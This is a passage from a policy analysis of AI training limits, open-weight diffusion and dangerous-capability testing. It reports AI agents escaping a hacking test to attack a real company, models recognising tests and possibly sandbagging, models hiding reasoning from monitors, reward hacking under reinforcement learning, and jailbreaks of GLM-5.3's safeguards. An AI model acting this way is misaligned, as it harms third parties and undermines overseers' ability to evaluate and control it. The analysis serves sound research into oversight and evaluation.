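Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers now want low loss because it means a better model, but under a limit they would want a capable model whose loss looked high.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be excellent at everything else. A developer could get around a limit with a subtler version. For example, making a model with a loss of 0.76 assign 10,000 times less probability to 1% of the correct tokens would raise its measured loss to about 0.85, because 1% of ln(10,000) is about 0.09. A little more training could then undo the change.

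An inspector who looked at individual tokens would notice this trick because a few would have enormous losses, but a developer could spread the damage across more tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) says he thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test text would be trivial. Developers could also stop pretraining at the limit and call everything afterwards post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between the two stages.

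A limit on pretraining would give even an honest developer reason to use a smaller pretrained model and much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this potentially less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score or pursue unintended goals. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the lengths a model may go to for a score.

Kaplan's figures also suggest that larger pretrained models may behave better. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. If size caused the improvement, a loss limit would also hold back better behaviour. But four models from one company are weak evidence that size matters, and Kaplan warns that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which could improve their scores without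 improving their behaviour elsewhere.

He also concedes part of Pachocki's case. A better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked. So making models more capable through heavier reinforcement learning may teach them bad habits, and doing it through stronger pretraining may make those habits harder to see.

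Better training methods would accumulate under a loss limit, as they would under a compute cap. Lorica (2026) notes this in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* when summarising Kaplan's reply. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, adds that a rival might steal these methods. He would rather limit compute, because he wants to slow AI research as well as the training of very capable models.

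### Comparing one developer with another

Developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same thousand-word passage. One developer's software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600. The loss per token is 0.80 for the first model and about 0.63 for the second, so the second seems to be well below the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

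Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that doesn't adjust for this would bind Anthropic sooner. He thinks a good-faith proposal should have dealt with this from the start. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy.

The usual adjustment is to divide the total loss by the length of the original text in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. This gives the loss in "bits per byte", where a byte is roughly one English character. If the thousand words take up 6,000 bytes, both models in the example have a loss of 0.24 bits per byte.

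A loss limit would still require a choice of test text. Anthropic and OpenAI measured their losses on their own data, and Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A model trained mainly on code would do better on OpenAI's test than on a collection of novels. Ivanov's results are encouraging because, after adjusting for tokens, he got much the same answer with web text, code and a mixture of other material. He had the advantage of working with models that anyone can download.

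For closed models, the best evidence comes from Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819. Microsoft splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does, so the two companies' losses are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said the loss was in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and called the access to OpenAI's data a special case. To make similar comparisons, other companies would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

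Microsoft's comparison also gives a rough estimate of 0.82 for the loss of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in. Any limit from 0.68 to 0.70 would have allowed that base model.

### Loss as one measure among several

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines about a speed limit implied. Pachocki wrote about limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan supports sharing loss figures. Kaplan would add a capability index that accounts for post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also favours having outside auditors based at the developer and a delay before the developer uses a new model to build the next one.

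Loss stays useful for longer than the capability tests on that list. By the time of GPT-4, developers had largely exhausted the benchmarks of GPT-3's time, and a test cannot rank models that all get full marks. OpenAI has used the same loss measure from GPT-3.5 to its latest models. Loss also gives a warning before post-training begins, while a developer can still decide what to do with the model.

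These qualities make loss better suited to triggering tests than to serving as a cap. If loss gives a lower bound on ability, an unusually low loss is a good reason to test a model thoroughly, even though a higher loss doesn't prove that a model is safe. A regulator could require tests whenever a model set a new record on either loss or a capability index. Of the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 would have needed testing because of its loss and o3 because of its score. A manipulated loss figure would also do less damage under this rule, because the capability index could still trigger the tests.

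A rule based on each developer's own record would not need a common test set either. Mowshowitz argues that loss figures are useful even when outsiders cannot compare companies, because they show how quickly each company's pretraining is improving.

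## What a limit achieves once capable AI is widely available

Limits on compute, pretraining loss or the number of developers apply to models that nobody has trained yet. The sceptic's third premise is that such limits leave much of the risk in place once capable AI is widely available. This is true of the risk from abilities that models already have. For new abilities, it depends on how quickly they spread from the first developer to the rest, and on whether a limit restricts every developer or only the leading ones.

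### Degrees of availability

The developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. The developer may then offer it to vetted customers, and later to anyone who signs up, while keeping the parameters on its own servers. Some developers go further and release an open-weight model.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Because of this ability, Anthropic gave the model only to vetted security teams.

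A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

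The Chinese company Z.ai moved much faster towards full release with GLM-5.3. In August it gave selected security partners access and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer ban users or watch for misuse, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

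| Who can use the model | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, unless somebody has stolen the weights |
| Vetted customers | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | Claude Fable 5 | Yes, but customers keep the answers they have saved |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | GLM-5.3 | No |

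A ban on new training would not change who can use the models in this table. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI had a similar experience with an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

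Weights already in circulation can also become more dangerous, because their owners can post-train them or connect them to better tools on hardware far too small for an inspector to notice. Defenders can use the same weights to look for flaws in their own systems.

### How far open-weight models lag

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was 93 days behind the best closed models. It was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index combining many tests was Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September, and Raschka counted the days since then. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American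 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, according to Epoch AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), who make this comparison in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

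Timing accounts for part of the difference between a three-month gap and a gap of six or seven months. Epoch AI measured the gap before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, when GLM-5.3 was no longer new. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, roughly four to five months after closed models reached the same level.

AI hacking ability had also just improved unusually fast. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps since it began testing in 2023. An open-weight model that falls slightly short of the new level matches only closed models from before the jump, so it looks older.

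Hacking ability can spread faster than general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026.

The size of the gap can depend as much on the choice of test as on the subject. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, in which a model has to break into one computer after another across a company network. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test or accidentally train on its questions, so estimates that rely on public tests probably understate the gap.

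The gap can also narrow or widen. AISI estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, and at four to seven months in mid-2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that the overall gap could widen to nine months, because the United States had restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and American developers had become better at stopping rivals from copying their models.

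Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended configuration uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, for models that need less hardware. In September 2026, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. Even a single chip can be expensive data-centre hardware. Inkling-Small, one of the smaller models, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32.

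In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of no more than a year earlier. If that is still true, a good home computer can now run a model about as capable as the best of late 2025.

Most criminals do not need to wait until consumer hardware can run capable models, because they can rent chips. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Consumer hardware matters more for secrecy, since a cloud company can investigate a suspicious customer but cannot see what someone runs on a home computer.

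### How an ability spreads

Releasing a model's weights spreads its abilities at once. Without open weights, other developers have to wait until they can afford to train a comparable model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses this slower route. In the paper's model, a developer's performance depends on how much it spends on training compute and how much performance it gets per dollar, which rises with better algorithms and cheaper chips.

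This improvement lowers the cost of any given ability, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"). It also lets a developer train a better model on the same budget (the "performance effect"). The developers with the most money therefore reach each new ability first, and are usually working on the next one by the time others catch up.

The wait for a poorer developer is

years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

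where a "fivefold" yearly fall counts as 5. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year and the operations a dollar buys double every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips. The cost of a fixed ability then falls about fivefold a year. A company that can afford a tenth of today's cost waits about 17 months, and a university group that can afford a thousandth waits a little over four years. By then, the richest developer could spend its original budget on a model that would have cost a thousand times as much at the start.

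Pilz and colleagues then relax their simplifying assumptions. The leaders have increased their budgets faster than anyone else and keep many of their best methods secret, so their lead can last longer than the formula implies. Groups that get a model's weights through publication or theft don't have to wait until they can train their own. This helps explain how an ability can reach the public within months when most groups would need years to train it independently.

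The leaders' advantage also shrinks when an ability reaches a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain, and everyone else has caught up. If a certain level of skill is enough to do serious damage, attackers only have to reach that level, however far ahead the leading models are by then.

The analysis supports watching the richest developers closely more strongly than it supports a pause among those developers alone. Pilz and colleagues note that a pause works best while few developers can train the model in question, and that a long pause would require global coordination because the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers who can.

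### Distillation and other ways to follow

A developer that is behind can catch up sooner by learning from the leaders. The best-known method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, mainly on software engineering and long tasks.

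A student model learns more from a teacher's answers and reasoning than from its answers alone, so Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of the reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. But hiding the reasoning does little to protect programming skill, because customers can see each step when Claude edits their files and runs tests. A distiller can use those tests to check which answers are good enough to train on.

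Distillation is only part of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting", a term for cycling in the shelter of the rider ahead. A follower can also use techniques that others have already shown to work, buy training datasets months later at a fraction of the price, hire researchers who know what the leaders are doing, or steal secrets.

ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation.

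That estimate is plausible but rests on thin evidence, much of it from DeepSeek's experiments with R1. The institute also assumes that compute is the main reason one developer is ahead of another. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called Kimi K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). If Chinese researchers are better at saving compute than the institute assumes, having nobody to follow would set them back less than seven months. Both figures also count from the public release of American models, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for the time companies use their best models privately before release.

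### How long a limit delays a new ability

We can use these figures to estimate what a limit would achieve. Suppose the leading American developers would have a model with a new hacking ability 12 months from now. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, they would have one in month 19, and one of them would publish the weights soon afterwards.

Suppose a limit stops only the American companies, starting today. The Chinese developers can still learn from every model released so far, but in about seven months they will have caught up and will have nothing new to copy. If they keep up their pace anyway, they reach the ability in month 19, with no delay. If they advance as though they had never had anyone to follow, they are 14 months behind the old American schedule and get there in month 26. The actual date should fall between the two, since they would keep what they had already learned.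 A limit on the American companies alone therefore delays the open-weight version by at most seven months.

A limit that binds everyone delays an ability until better algorithms bring the compute it needs below the cap. Suppose the ability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and the cap is 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms then have to become 100 times more efficient, which takes about 44 months if efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, or 31 months if it grows sixfold.

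| Limit | Leading American developers reach the ability | Chinese developers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 19 |
| On the American leaders only | Not while the limit lasts | Between months 19 and 26 |
| On everyone, at 10^25 FLOP | Around month 44 | Around month 44 or somewhat later |

The delay under a universal cap could be longer than 44 months if smaller experiments slowed the search for better algorithms. It could be shorter if developers obtained the ability by post-training existing weights, or if a government secretly trained a larger model. Inspectors would have to catch most attempts of both kinds, and they might not, because small clusters of chips are hard to find.

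Both kinds of limit also reduce the time developers have to help defenders before a new ability becomes public. Without a limit, American developers have the ability seven months before the public does. A limit on the leaders alone removes this period, and the first developer to reach the ability may be one that publishes its model's weights. A universal cap shortens the period, because every developer large enough to train at the cap uses the same amount of compute, and the leaders stay ahead only through better methods.

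ChinaTalk also considers a rule that doesn't limit training but makes companies wait longer before releasing new models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. The rule would delay the spread of a new ability while leaving the leading companies free to use it for defence. It would not prevent an accident inside the company, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

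### Preparing for abilities that will spread anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should concentrate on resilience, by strengthening defences at the points where attacks do their damage, rather than restrict who may have powerful AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

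The Firefox test is a good example of where this approach works. The exploits depended on the delay between a security fix being published and reaching users' computers. A browser maker that shortened this delay would protect its users from human attackers and from every model, including those that nobody can withdraw.

Government agencies have begun to take the same view of hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

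Resilience also has weaknesses. Pilz and colleagues expect advanced models to help defenders in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find flaws before a weaker one exploits them. But they warn that other fields may favour the attacker. For example, a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Better defences are also poor protection against loss of control, because defenders might have to rely on AI systems they could not control either. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this because they expect AI to change society gradually, over decades. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has much more reason to want a limit.

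Delay can also support resilience, because defences take time to build. The clearest example is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software between its announcement in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That is a large head start, though someone still had to write a fix for each flaw and users had to install it.

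Supporters of a cap can cite this as evidence that a few months are worth having, but Anthropic gained those months by restricting access to a finished model. A training limit strict enough to prevent Mythos Preview would have denied the defenders their best tool. If the limit had applied only to American companies, GLM-5.3 or a similar model might have been the first with those abilities.

The value of a delay also depends on what defenders still have to do. A browser maker can probably learn within seven months to ship its fixes faster. Replacing the old software in hospitals and power stations will take years. Of the limits compared here, only one that applied to everyone could provide that much time.

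## Testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities

The sceptic's fourth premise, that developers and governments can monitor dangerous capabilities directly, is about half right for general-purpose models. A good test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, and companies have restricted models because of such results. Tests are much worse at proving that a model lacks an ability, and people can't write tests for dangers they haven't thought of.

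### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin with a threat scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a method. For example, a criminal gang might want to lock a medium-sized company's files and demand a ransom. The evaluators then work out what the gang would need to be able to do: get into the company's network, move between its computers, take control of the important ones and copy the files out.

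The evaluators then build tasks that require those abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) consider it the best public measure of this kind of hacking. They want a test to be hard enough that the best models don't all get top marks, to resemble the real harm, and to have results that other researchers have confirmed. Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, is now too easy because leading models solve about 93% of it.

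A model's first attempt at a task rarely shows its full ability, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance by giving it tools, letting it work for a long time and running it repeatedly. On AISI's simulated network, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved models' progress by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

To measure uplift, evaluators also need a comparison with people who lack the model. In biological trials, for example, one group plans with the model and another with only the internet. For hacking, evaluators can compare what the model can do with what criminals already achieve without it.

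Finally, someone has to decide how to respond to the test results. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

The results from AISI's network show how quickly an ability can appear:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
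|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a smaller token budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished the attack three times as often. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed this difference in completion rates, which matters most to a victim.

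### Where companies set their thresholds

Companies disagree about which results should trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of three leading developers as they stood in spring 2026. (Anthropic issued a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that July.)

| Company | Hacking | Biological weapons, lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None; it dropped the category in February 2026 | The model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds |
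| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift to cause additional harm "at severe scale" | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors", with additional harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |

OpenAI defines its hacking threshold by what a model can do, so laboratory tests can provide much of the evidence needed to decide whether a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, which also depends on how many attackers would use the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A model could therefore cross one threshold and not the other.

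OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical". OpenAI says High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, whereas Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model would be Critical in hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the wording. OpenAI measures the biological assistance its models give against the tools available in 2021. A company that compared its new model with its rivals' current ones would usually find that the new model added little risk, even if all the models were becoming more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several companies do measure risk relative to competitors.

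Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. These scores cover written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy requires.

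Anthropic has run into the problem of vague wording itself. Its higher biological threshold covers models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons more destructive than past pandemics. In April 2026 the company wrote that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" gave such help. It judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold in the intended sense, and said it would probably revise the text. That judgement may well have been right, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can reinterpret it after seeing the result.

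Some commitments also depend on what other companies do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously promised to adopt some safeguards on its own but now only recommends them to the whole industry. It still commits to keeping certain protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in hacking, which triggered safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on AISI's network, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic nevertheless gave the model only to vetted security teams, a tighter restriction than OpenAI's. This was a good decision, but no rule required it, so outsiders could not have predicted it.

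Anterola and colleagues propose, as a shared minimum, that any model that can complete the 32-step attack within a budget of 100 million tokens should face stronger safeguards. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after even one success. One success is therefore enough to meet their rule, though that is still a sensible threshold for an alarm.

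### Estimating the expected harm

A threshold based on ability leaves open how much damage a model would do in practice. Anterola and colleagues estimate this for each kind of attack with a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One method calculates the harm with and without a model, and takes the difference as the harm that the model adds. It then multiplies that difference by a number representing how openly the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights potentially as more.

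As an example with invented numbers, suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 4%, the expected harm rises by $40 million, to $60 million a year.

| Who can use the model | Invented multiplier | Added harm per year |
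|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | 0.01 | $0.4 million |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $4 million |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $40 million |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | 2 | $80 million |

If the government tolerated $5 million of added harm, the developer could serve vetted customers but not the public. If criminals already had an equally good model, the expected harm would be $60 million even without the new one, so the new model would add none.

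Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from hacking. They assume that hacking without AI causes roughly $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, though the figure could plausibly be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The researchers call these figures illustrative because they chose most of the inputs themselves, including the multipliers for each kind of release.

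The $68 billion also leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI. The omission is large because nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, where the researchers think AI defences are most mature. Removing those crimes would still leave about $18 billion, so the conclusion that the total for public access exceeds $1 billion is more robust than the exact figure, though both depend on the same chosen inputs.

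For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead of harm, because nobody has experience of the harm. A model would cross the threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for three months. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic would not meet the threshold.

### Why biology has no numerical threshold

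Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the expected-harm formula to biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence. Records of cybercrime show roughly how often criminals attack, how often they succeed and what the damage costs. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often they succeed, and casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities but have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

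The tests are also weaker. No biological test meets all three of these conditions: it is still hard for the best models, several organisations have confirmed it, and it covers every step from an idea to the release of a pathogen. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, but an attacker also has to obtain materials, handle them skilfully and spread the pathogen.

A perfect score on a planning test reveals little about the overall danger, because an attack can still fail at later stages. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success at planning, 2% at production and 10% at release. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A model that made planning perfect would raise the overall chance only to 0.2%, whereas one that raised the chance of success at production to 20% would raise the overall chance to 1%.

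The stages may be less of a barrier than this suggests. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails to obtain a pathogen in one way may try another, and that automated laboratories could make practical skill less important. Their preferred threshold would be triggered by help with the practical stages, not by further gains in planning. They leave it inactive until experts have estimated the chance of success at each stage.

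### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested might hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models conversations from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Anthropic's biological trials show how hard it can be to tell from scores whether a model held back. Experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised the trial and held back, but the trials were small, so the drop could equally be due to chance.

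If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this casts much more doubt on its failures than on its successes. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, whether or not it believes the network is real. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents knew they were in a test and expected a scorer to read their transcripts, but they still attacked a real company.

Evaluators can also train a model to perform as well as it can. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples of the task often restored the ability without the password. However, a model that hid an ability to pursue its own goals might be harder to retrain, and evaluators may not have good examples of a task that no human can do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was still developing threat models and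 tests for "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on purpose.

### Abilities that weak testing misses

A model can also fail a test because the evaluators gave it too little time or too few attempts. On AISI's network, a model that fails every attempt with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

Ten attempts are also too few to rule out an ability. A model that completes the attack one time in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% after ten failures, but ten attempts are too few to support that figure. Even for Mythos Preview, AISI first reported three complete attacks in ten and later six.

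More testing would largely solve this problem. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%, evaluators would need to see a model fail 59 times in a row. A long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 59 of them would cost around $2,700. The best closed models cost more to run, but the expense would still be tiny compared with the cost of training them.

Better tools and further training can improve a model after the test, and this is hard to allow for. Developers can leave a margin below the threshold and repeat the test as tools improve. Once a model's weights are public, though, a later test can only warn people.

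### Harm before release

Most thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs before customers can use it, but a company's own staff usually start using it earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The expected-harm calculation would not have covered them, because it includes only human attackers who use a model. Anterola and colleagues even found that internal use was the only clearly acceptable arrangement for the most capable models.

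OpenAI's policy partly covered this danger. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 version probably required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if the model had High hacking ability. The policy did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

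The obvious response is to test models earlier, including during training, and to confine them until the results are in. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from internal use. But testing is also a form of internal use and can cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test. Realistic tests need realistic tools, so evaluators have to secure the test environment at least as carefully as a developer secures a finished product.

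### Dangers without a test

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public.

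The hacking tests that companies rely on poorly predicted this ability. AISI's network measures whether a model can carry out an attack, and other tests use known flaws in real software. Neither kind of test requires new mathematics. A weakness in a widely used algorithm could affect every program that depends on it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces today's methods of risk assessment to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke an accident into component failures and gave each a probability. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a model that can attempt almost any task on a computer. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrated on familiar categories.

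Defenders of monitoring can fairly count the cryptographic discovery as a success. The companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models, told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect newer cryptography, and the companies brought their own move to it forward to the first half of 2027. Experts who are free to explore a new model can find dangers that no fixed test covers.

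But this depended on both companies looking, recognising what they had found and choosing to report it. The two separate discoveries also suggest that other developers may soon have models capable of the same thing, and one of those developers might be less careful. A cap has the advantage that it can hold back abilities nobody has identified. But only a cap low enough to stop these models would have worked, and it would also have delayed the warning.

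### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared what people could do with them, regardless of their size. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

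Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent a combined thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

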